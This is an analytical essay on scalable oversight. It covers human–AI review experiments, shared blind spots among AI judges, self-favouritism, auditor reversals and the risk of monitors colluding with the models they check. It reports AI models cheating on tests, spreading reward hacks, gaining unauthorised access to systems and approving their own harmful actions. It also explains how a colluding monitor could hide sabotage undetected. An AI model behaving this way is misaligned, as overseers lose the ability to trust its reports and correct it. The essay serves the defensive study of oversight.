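Each of the 192 people faced one question on which the AI's original answer was wrong, and 72 of them caught the error. Tossing a coin would have caught about 96. The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the AI had switched to the right answer along the way. A few more successes came from slips, lucky guesses or existing knowledge. In 40, people had made progress by questioning the AI, usually by catching it in a contradiction. Contradictions were common in models of that generation, but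 someone who relies on finding them won't catch the errors of a model that is consistently wrong.

The second experiment gave people far better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks at $17.50 a question. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

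The list did not improve accuracy. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, and people without it answered 74% correctly. In the first of two waves of participants, the list lowered accuracy slightly. The list was not very good, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a beginner to something useful. Again, neither group exceeded the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

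More worrying for oversight, the 20 minutes of research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. The same happened in the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each of 45 questions they got right.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that people grew more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they confirmed any part of its explanation. One of their Lojban questions asks for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differ in a single word, which means "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Someone who looks up the word for "funeral" will find that the AI translated it correctly, but that word appears in both options, so checking it doesn't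 help choose between them. Wrong answers usually contain many true statements of this sort for people to confirm.

Another possible explanation is that the questions that misled GPT-4 may also mislead anyone who researches them, with or without an AI's answer. The researchers had ten people do the same work without AI, but ten are too few to settle the matter. Those ten were right on 73% of the questions, the same as people with help, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the 106. If this pattern holds in a larger group, advice moves everyone's accuracy closer to the AI's own, which helps a team with weak reviewers but hurts one that depends on its best reviewers.

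In the AAAI proceedings version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues (2026) say that their negative results apply to the simple methods they tried and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. But their standard of comparison applies to any method that adds human work. If the method scores lower than simply accepting the AI's answer, its accuracy does not yet justify the work.

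### Showing more than one side

If a single recommendation leads people to look for evidence that supports it, an assistant could instead argue for several answers and recommend none. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reports of illegal content. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal posts, and requires users to explain why a post is illegal, which few know the law well enough to do.

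The 450 participants, all living in Germany, each looked through a mock social media feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. For each illegal post, they had to choose the right provision of German law, such as the one on hate speech or incitement to crime. A third had no AI, a third saw one suggested provision with a short justification, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the assistant was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

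| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a justification | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, the second design raised accuracy by 28 points, even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger arguments. When the AI was right, the second design lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Decisions also took longer with the second design, at a median of 236 seconds compared with 204.

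These experimental figures show the problem with relying on averages. Taken at face value, they mean that the single suggestion gives higher average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. With an AI that is right on 95% of posts, average accuracy would be 84.7% with the single suggestion and 81.6% with the other design, so a platform that went by the average would choose the single suggestion. Its users would then judge wrongly in 54% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 26% under the other design.

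The most harmful errors were those close to the truth. Participants could often tell that a wholly irrelevant provision was wrong, but a closely related one, such as incitement in place of hate speech, misled many of them. The arguments for and against helped most with errors of this second kind, but they did not help people write better explanations of why a post was illegal. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, the arguments also did not reduce the number of people who wanted the post removed.

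Two other experiments partly support this result. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the AI. They caught more of its errors than the others did, although their overall accuracy was not reliably higher. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing raters opposing outputs also prevented over-reliance, but the raters gained nothing from the outputs even when the AI was right. They had twice as much text to read as raters in any other condition, and the researchers suspect that many ignored it. Seeing several sides seems to make people less likely to accept a wrong answer fairly consistently, but whether it also leaves them better informed depends on whether they read the arguments.

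### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Each of these experiments covers a single kind of task, but people and AI work together on many others. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers.

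Both collections of experiments report differences in average performance in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary, so that different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations in the earlier collection and 0.53 in the later one. A gain of 0.53 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better separately, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations in the earlier collection and 0.35 in the later one. The two collections share almost no studies, and the later one mostly covers a different kind of AI system, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real.

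The second comparison in the 2026 analysis rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. Without that test, experimenters can't distinguish a person who uses advice well from one who copies it. People gained most where the AI was stronger than they were, but copying would produce the same pattern. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the three researchers work, the 2024 analysis found that combinations were more likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI. Jain and colleagues deliberately created that situation by giving people only the sentences on which the AI was weak.

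The 2026 analysis found that people gained more when the AI gave explanations. This is compatible with the finding of Jain and colleagues, despite appearing to contradict it, because the analysis measures average performance. An explanation that makes people follow the AI more closely will raise the average whenever the AI is usually right, even if people catch fewer of its errors. The analysis does not separate the cases where the AI was wrong. It also combines accuracy with speed and creative quality, and its comparisons between kinds of experiment are exploratory, so other differences between the experiments could explain the results.

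The 2026 analysis itself relied on AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract data. The researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage and had a second AI, from a different model family, check a larger sample. They warn that models from different families may still make similar errors, and that their own checks were too small to formally test reliability.

When a person advised by an AI is less accurate than the AI alone, the failure is less serious in oversight than elsewhere. A hospital that wants the most accurate diagnosis might reasonably remove the person, but doing so in oversight would leave the AI's verdict unchecked. People who lower average accuracy can still be worth including if they catch important errors even after seeing the AI's advice.

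### Experts, rare errors and dishonest help

Nearly all the people in the individual experiments were hired online for work outside their profession. Even among the 116 people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, including the ten who worked unassisted, only 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. Experts would know more to begin with, which should help them resist wrong advice. They might also gain less from right advice, as Jain and colleagues' practised raters did. The 2026 analysis suggests the opposite, since people recruited through crowdwork sites gained less from AI than other participants did. None of these studies tested, say, experienced security engineers reviewing code with a current model. The assistants in the fact-checking, law and Lojban experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and a present-day model would make fewer errors and probably explain them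 better.

The assistants were also wrong far more often than a company would tolerate. The AI erred on about 40% of the 280 sentences in the fact-checking experiment, on a quarter of the questions about law, medicine and Lojban, and on half of the illegal posts. Researchers need frequent errors to get results in a reasonable time. But an overseer whose assistant errs once in 1,000 cases will usually see hundreds of correct verdicts before a wrong one, with nothing to keep them alert. These experiments do not measure what share of errors people catch under such conditions, but it would probably not be larger.

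None of the assistants in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone. Their errors were either honest mistakes or planted by the researchers. A dishonest assistant could choose its errors, and the illegal-content experiment suggests that near misses would work best. It could also avoid contradicting itself, so people could not catch it the way some caught GPT-3.5. Even if the assistant only supplies quotations, the safest form of help in these experiments, it still chooses what to quote, and a rater who reads nothing else will not see what it left out.

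## Why checks that share blind spots are worth less

If two assistants each miss one fault in ten, one can still be much more useful than the other, depending on how often each errs on the same cases as the model it helps to judge. An assistant's average accuracy does not measure this overlap.

### What a second check adds

Two checks are independent if learning that one of them missed a fault does not change the chance that the other missed it too. Suppose that the first check misses a share m₁ of all faults and the second a share m₂, and call the correlation between their misses r. The chance that a fault gets past both is

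m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

The part before the plus sign is the chance for independent checks, for which r is 0. The rest is the extra overlap, and the square root in it is the product of the two checks' standard deviations. If each check misses 10% of faults, the formula gives:

| Correlation r | Faults that get past both checks | Of 100 faults the first check misses, the second catches |
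|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

If two checks each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when the checks are independent, but 6.4% do when their misses have a correlation of 0.6. The overseer would do better with an independent second check that missed half of all faults, since only 5% would then get past both.

The problem remains even if the checks improve. If each missed only 1% of faults, two independent checks would let through 1 fault in 10,000, a hundred times fewer than before. With the correlation still at 0.6, about 60 in 10,000 would get through, only about ten times fewer than before.

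The evaluated model is often the first check on its own work. A coding agent that rereads its code corrects the mistakes it notices, so the overseer sees only the ones it missed. Suppose the agent and the overseer's AI assistant each miss 10% of the agent's faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6. The assistant will catch only 36 of every 100 faults the agent left in. A person who also misses 10%, but independently of both, would catch 90. Deferring to the assistant makes the person's misses correlate with the agent's, so they would catch only 36 if they always accepted its verdict, and 63 if they accepted it in a random half of cases.

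In a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters' errors became more correlated with the AI's as the raters received more help. On the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, the reported accuracy figures imply a correlation of about 0.10 for raters without help, 0.17 for those who saw search results and quotations, and 0.44 for those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The rater and the AI were both wrong on about 15% of sentences without help, 14% with search results and quotations, and 22% with reasoning and verdicts as well.

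### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the assistant helps only if different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another. For every pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

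On the first leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models picking wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. The real models agreed 60% of the time. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more often than others, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. The researchers' regression also implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree more often than two average models, by about 13 points on the first leaderboard and 5 on the second. Buying from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee a different model. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though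 Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

They also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one. It understated the accuracy of models better than itself, a limit that Soboroff predicted for machine-written answer keys.

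These percentages measure whether two models give the same wrong answer, so they can't be used as r in the formula, which measures whether the models fail on the same cases. The closest figure to r comes from a third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The differences between the models' ratings and human ratings had an average correlation of about 0.65 across models. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because wherever the human rating was itself odd, all the models would differ from it in the same direction, and the calculation counts that as a shared mistake.

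Accurate models also agree often simply because both are right, which makes raw agreement a poor measure of shared blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would agree. The measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as independent ones and rises towards 1 as they agree more often. For example, two independent models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81% of them. If two real models with that accuracy agreed on 90%, they would score a little under 0.5.

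Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Meta model's, although the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the larger one 51%.

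The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. An overseer who replaces an old assistant with the best model on the market may therefore get fewer misses overall, but those misses may overlap more with the mistakes of the model under evaluation.

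Both studies used short questions with known answers and models much weaker than today's, so they don't show how often current models overlook the same act of sabotage in a long transcript. But given their results, anyone who assumes that two companies' models make independent errors needs evidence for it.

### Favouritism towards a model's own work

A judge may also pass a fault it can detect, because the work is its own or a related model's. Hiding the author's identity may reduce this favouritism, but it will not help if the judge shares the evaluated model's false belief. A model that deliberately conceals faults poses a third, separate problem.

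A strong model may score its own answers highly because they are better, so a high score doesn't prove favouritism. A fair test changes only what the judge believes about who produced the work. Anthropic describes such a test in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Several Claude models graded transcripts of an AI agent from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour. In some transcripts, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions. The graders were told either that Claude had produced the transcript or that another company's model had, but a weaker Claude model had produced them all.

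Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, clearly favoured transcripts with the Claude label. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6 the difference was under 0.2 points, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview it was under 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a small bias in the later Opus 4.7, at most 0.4 points in any version of the test, and no measurable bias in Opus 4.8.

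In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that models favoured work they had just done in the same conversation much more than work that was only labelled as their own. In one test, a model wrote patches (small changes to a program) to fix known problems, and rated how likely each was to be correct. The researchers then ran the patches against the project's own tests. When the model saw its patches in a new conversation, as material from a user, it rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the request for a rating followed the patch in the same conversation, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Its ratings rose most for the patches that didn't work.

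The effect was worse in a test of security. The researchers hid instructions in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten.

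An overseer can easily fix the problem by pasting the work into a new conversation, but noticing it is harder. When Khullar and colleagues had a model rate another model's patches in the same follow-up format, it still ranked working patches above failing ones 99% of the time. A developer who tests a monitor on another model's work will therefore overestimate how well the monitor performs.

The 99% for a model's own patches is also evidence against dismissing a model's review of its own work, because the model recognised nearly all its failures when it was shown them in a new conversation. But these were single patches that either passed a set of tests or didn't, so the result may not extend to subtler faults. The AI reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues tested also did worse on its own model's code.

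### Who judged Claude Opus 4.8

The difference between favouritism and shared error matters for a criticism of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, which is that most of the evaluators were other Claude models. The system card describes who did what:

| Part of the assessment | Material | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour during training | Several hundred thousand transcripts | Opus 4.7 summarised and rated them, and researchers read summaries and related transcripts |
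| Automated audit | About 2,600 sessions | Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 ran the sessions, and Claude models scored them |
| Adherence to Anthropic's written principles for Claude | About 1,000 transcripts | Opus 4.7 |
| Signs of deliberate underperformance | 780 transcripts | Mythos Preview, with a researcher reading the five it flagged |
| Petri, an open-source audit | 346 scenarios | Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro |

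These models come from one company and share much of their training, so their agreement may show only that Claude models think alike. Anthropic itself says that a model may score well on adherence to the company's principles because it reasons about situations in the same way as its grader. But Anthropic doubts that Opus 4.7's biases explain much of Opus 4.8's high scores, and cites the labelling test as evidence.

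That test can't show whether a judge shares blind spots with Opus 4.8, because it compares the grades the judge gives the same transcripts under two labels. A judge with a blind spot overlooks the fault under both labels, so the difference between the grades is still zero. A judge that shares many blind spots with Opus 4.8 and one that shares none could both produce the reported result. The test is good evidence that Opus 4.8 doesn't favour work labelled as Claude's, but the criticism is mainly about shared error.

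Anthropic has better evidence than the labelling test. Its staff spent more than a hundred hours on the assessment and read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves. Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran the Petri audit. Two of its three judges came from other developers, and Opus 4.8 ranked as the best-behaved publicly available model on nearly every measure. The institute also ran its own tests and found no case of the model sabotaging safety research unprompted. These outside checks were narrower than the internal audit. Petri used about a quarter as many scenarios, with no real tools or transcripts.

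A related model can still be a useful critic. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model judged the draft broadly accurate but pointed out that the assessment had no test specifically for training-gaming (behaving well in training only to score well). Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable.

Three further pieces of evidence would answer the criticism more directly. The published Petri chart averages the three judges' scores. Separate scores would show whether Opus 4.7, compared with the other two judges, is more lenient towards Opus 4.8 than towards other companies' models. To find blind spots common to all three judges, which separate scores would not reveal, Anthropic could plant known faults in transcripts and count how many each judge misses and how many all three miss. It could also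 have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI judges passed, because reading only flagged transcripts, as with the five in the table, can expose false alarms but not misses. If people read 300 passed transcripts and found no serious fault, Anthropic could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passed transcripts contained one that a careful reader would notice. At ten minutes each, that would take 50 hours.

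Using other companies' models for everything would mean sending competitors some audit sessions that included copies of Anthropic's internal code, which Anthropic would presumably be reluctant to do. The criticism is a good reason to be less confident in the internal scores, but it does not show that any of them is wrong.

### People share blind spots too

Defenders of AI judges can reply that human reviewers are not independent of one another either, and Jain and colleagues' figures support this. If three of their unassisted raters made errors independently, a majority vote would be right about 84.5% of the time. The actual rate was only 80.6%, evidently because some sentences misled many people at once. Goel and colleagues also note that people have their own form of favouritism, citing evidence that recruiters prefer candidates whose skills resemble their own.

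People are also not independent of the models they judge. Models learn from human writing, including its errors, and training on human approval tends to leave the faults that raters miss, as Wen and colleagues found. A reviewer who resembles the raters will share many of their blind spots, even if no AI takes part in the review.

So refusing AI assistance doesn't by itself make a check independent. But the reply is overstated if it means that people are as uniform as models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett which found that, on creative tasks, different models' responses resemble each other much more than different people's do. That may not hold for judging faults. The correlation of 0.10 between unassisted raters and the AI is more relevant, but it comes from one experiment and covers only sentences the AI was unsure about.

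Shared blind spots matter most when the same kind of fault recurs. Suppose half of all human reviewers can't see a certain fault, and it appears in ten transcripts, each read by a different reviewer chosen at random. The chance that all ten reviewers miss it is about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose a single AI assistant reads all ten transcripts and has a 50% chance of having this blind spot. If it does, it will probably miss the fault every time. The average miss rate is 50% in both cases, but the human reviewers will almost certainly discover that the fault exists.

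### Arranging for independence

An overseer who can't find an independent judge can try to make one, most obviously by using an assistant from another developer. This also removes any tendency for the assistant to favour models from its own developer. On the evidence from Kim and colleagues, the change reduces shared errors only modestly, so the overseer should measure the effect. They recommend testing each pairing of judge and evaluated model against known answers. With 100 planted faults and two checks that each miss 10%, about one fault should get past both if the checks are independent, and about six if their misses have a correlation of 0.6. The result applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

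Giving the second check different information may do more. If two models both learned from their training data that lemons cure cancer, giving one of them a medical database could keep it from repeating the other's mistake, even if the models are otherwise identical. Similarly, one check might read a program while another runs it. A misleading comment in the code can deceive the check that reads it but doesn't change what happens when the program runs. Reading the code may also reveal that it was written to pass simple tests, which the check that runs it could miss.

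A third arrangement keeps the judge from seeing other verdicts, or the evaluated model's defence of its work, until it has decided. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment on what happens when the evaluated model can reply, using 150 invented cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosures about a model's weaknesses. In each case, an AI model called the actor made a decision based on some evidence, but not enough to satisfy the relevant policy. A second model, the auditor, gave a private first verdict. In most versions the actor then responded, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

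In one case, the actor wanted to certify a model that had passed its overall test but did badly for a group of small-business customers. The auditor at first correctly objected that the evidence did not meet the policy. The actor conceded the gap and suggested that disclosure and later testing would resolve it. In 12% of cases where the actor replied, an auditor that had first objected later approved the decision, sometimes with caveats, although the actor had supplied no new evidence. In the 25 cases without a reply, no auditor wrongly approved. Telling the auditor to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation in place of evidence cut the 12% rate to 4%.

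The experiment was small. Even if the true rate of wrongful approval had also been 12% without a reply, 25 cases would contain none about 4% of the time. But the reversals are worrying regardless of the comparison, because the auditor had already found the fault. It was able to judge adequately, but lost its independence because of what it read next. The essay concludes that independence is a property of the whole system around an auditor, as financial auditors learned long ago from firms that choose and pay their own auditors.

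Forbidding all replies would also prevent the evaluated model from correcting an auditor that had misread the evidence. The essay suggests a narrower rule, under which an objection stands unless the actor supplies evidence that meets it or the auditor explains why the requirement doesn't apply. Deciding what counts as new evidence is hard, because a new analysis of old facts can be a legitimate answer. An overseer could instead record the auditor's first verdict and have a person review every later change from objection to approval. If reversals were as common as in this experiment, that person would have to read at least one case in eight.

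## When the assistant may be working against the overseer

An assistant may fail to report a fault because it shares the evaluated model's blind spots, or because it detects the fault and colludes to hide it. The overseer gets the same clean verdict either way, but collusion is harder to guard against because the assistant can choose which faults to hide.

### Why hidden faults are worse than missed ones

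Suppose an assistant reviews transcripts that contain 1,000 faults, ten of them acts of serious sabotage, and reports 990 of the faults. If its ten misses fall at random, there is about a 90% chance that it has reported every act of sabotage. If it colludes, it can leave out exactly the ten acts of sabotage. It has caught 99% of the faults in both cases, so the overseer can't detect the collusion from its average accuracy.

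Honest mistakes aren't perfectly random either, because training on human approval tends to leave the ones that reviewers miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to safety research done by AI. But such training favours faults that are hard to notice, whether or not they do much harm, while a colluding assistant can favour the harmful ones.

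Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, compares the problem to reviewing an employee's work. A manager who suspects that the employee wants the company to fail needs much stricter standards than one who worries that the employee makes slips or tries too hard to get good performance reviews. A saboteur can plan to stay undetected long after the review, and can behave well even in tests that would reward bad behaviour. Carlsmith adds that scientists' good record of judging one another's work offers limited comfort, because they have generally not faced much deliberate sabotage.

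### Grounds for trusting a model

A model is trusted if its users have good reason to think it is not working against them, and untrusted otherwise. An untrusted model may still be honest, since the label describes what the users know about the model. Researchers study how well trusted models can monitor untrusted ones, and whether untrusted models would collude if they monitored each other.

The grounds for trust can include limits on what the model is able to do, knowledge of how its developer trained it, its record in tests, and inspection of its internal workings. Anthropic used all four in its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, which it published in February 2026. METR read an unredacted copy and gave its opinion of each main claim in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

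| Ground for trust | Anthropic's claim | METR's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of training | Current training practices are relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Mostly agrees |
| Test record and inspection of internals | Simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, monitoring of early use and outside tests found no evidence of such goals | Agrees |
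| Limited ability to deceive | The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these tests | Uncertain |
| Limited ability to act | The model can't reason secretly or carry out complex long-term plans well enough to do ambitious harm despite monitoring | Agrees |

METR was uncertain about the third claim partly because it knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. On one set of METR's long software tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR considered this less serious than a hidden plan, but thought other misbehaviour might also have gone unnoticed. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence of the model's limits was a survey of 16 employees. Five of them at first thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably soon would with better tools, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed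 up.

Anthropic tested for something close to collusion by having Claude models monitor other instances of themselves in scenarios where a model with bad goals might want to overlook misconduct. It saw nothing worrying, but the samples were small and an older Claude model did most of the grading. METR also expects that models can recognise such scenarios as artificial. The experts interviewed by the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether evidence from scenarios of this kind is meaningful at all.

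A clean test record is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest model would have failed the test. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model would collude, and the model then passes a test that honest models always pass. If the test exposes 90% of colluding models, that chance falls to about 0.5%. If it exposes only 20% of them, because the others recognise it as a test, the chance falls only to about 4%. Test results therefore become weaker grounds for trust as models get better at recognising tests, even if the results don't change.

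Inspecting a model's internals could help because it can provide evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Carlsmith argues that if researchers could tell what an AI was trying to do, they would have strong evidence about its work even when they couldn't judge that work directly. Weaker tools that only ruled out certain kinds of active deception would also be useful. But Carlsmith grants that a sufficiently capable model might learn to manipulate its internal states too.

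### Weak and trusted, or strong and untrusted

A less capable assistant is easier to trust, but it is also worse at finding faults. An overseer may therefore have to choose between a weak model that is probably honest and a strong one that might not be.

Suppose a trusted model catches 50 of every 100 faults. An untrusted model catches 90 if it is honest and none if it colludes. If c is the chance that it colludes, the number it catches on average is

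90 × (1 − c)

This equals 50 when c is 1 − 50/90, or about 44%. Going by the average, the overseer should use the untrusted model unless the probability of collusion is higher than that.

Suppose there are ten faults and each model catches five on average. If the trusted model catches each fault independently, it will miss all ten only about once in 1,000 reviews, so it will almost certainly reveal that something is wrong. The untrusted model will miss all ten at least 44% of the time, and few overseers would want to rely on a review with that risk.

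The average also counts every missed fault as equally harmful. An assistant has little reason to cover up clumsy code, so if it colludes, the evaluated model is probably doing something much worse. Let h be how many times as harmful a missed fault is, on average, when the assistant colludes. Choosing the untrusted model prevents 40 ordinary misses if it is honest and adds 50 more harmful ones if it colludes. It is the better choice only if 40 × (1 − c) is greater than 50 × h × c, which means that c must be below

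40 / (40 + 50h)

| How many times as harmful a miss is under collusion (h) | Highest acceptable chance of collusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 10 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |

If h is 100, the model that passed the strict test in the earlier example, with a 0.5% chance of collusion, would be worth using, but the one that passed the weak test, with a 4% chance, would not. Nobody can measure c or h precisely, so the table is mainly useful for showing how confident an overseer needs to be.

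These thresholds generously assume that the trusted model still catches half the faults that a more capable model has tried to hide. If it caught only a tenth of them, the threshold for an h of 100 would rise from 0.8% to nearly 4%, because the overseer would lose less by giving up the trusted model.

An overseer with the resources to run both models can use both and have people follow up any fault that either one reports. If the two make independent errors, together they catch 95% of faults when the stronger, untrusted model is honest and 50% when it colludes. Using both takes more time and raises more false alarms, and the benefit disappears if people treat the stronger model's approval as final. For important reviews at Anthropic, METR similarly recommends using several different models and, ideally, human review, to lower the risks of collusion and of one system missing something important.

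Some researchers hope to avoid the dilemma by building trust gradually. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, a model that people have cleared helps to assess a slightly more capable one, which then helps to assess its successor. The gap between the assistant and the model being assessed stays small, but each step depends on the earlier ones, because a single wrong clearance could let a dishonest model help to assess the next. If each clearance has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong clearance in ten generations is about 18%.

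### The model that debugged its own tests

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software for testing that same model, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged the risk that a model with bad goals could influence the tools that measure what it can do. It also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

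A model that debugs tests can do more damage than one that only grades transcripts. A person can reread a transcript and overrule a bad grade, but a bad change to the testing software can distort every later result, and the transcripts may still look normal.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was not significant here. It considered its current training unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the tests may have run on software the model had helped to debug. How much this matters depends on which tests those were, and when Anthropic describes the risk, it mentions measuring capabilities but not searching for hidden goals. The first reason doesn't depend on those tests, so Anthropic's conclusion rests mainly on it.

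The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford criticised the practice in comments that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Wildeford credited Anthropic with publishing more detail than most companies would, but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority.

METR's review met part of this demand. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and agreed that the risk of the model's own misconduct substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But METR says Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though the company asked only for one minor point to be reworded. METR was also more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a company can't have when it decides whether to release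 a model.

Later events weakened Anthropic's first reason somewhat. On 30 July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic says a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises both reports.

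Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after these incidents. It still thinks its arguments probably support the "very low" rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An overseer who trusts an assistant because its developer's training usually produces well-behaved models now has slightly less reason to do so, although breaking into a computer system is a different failure from hiding another model's faults.

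### Cheating that spreads without collusion

AI agents can also adopt one another's misconduct without planning to protect each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade any workaround and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

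Only 7% of these agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. Of the agents who saw a cheat in the record that the automatic check had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

One of the experiments shows how this differs from collusion. Vaid added an AI reviewer that read each submission and accepted or rejected it. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers, yet it approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected". The workers were copying what they saw, whereas collusion between an assistant and the model it judges would have required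 the reviewer to recognise the cheats and approve them.

The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that a model will automatically cover for its copies, but the evidence is mild because the reviewer had no obvious reason to protect the workers. Vaid also did not test whether a reviewer becomes more lenient after reading cheats that the system has accepted. An overseer can avoid this possible effect by not showing the assistant the evaluated agents' shared record.

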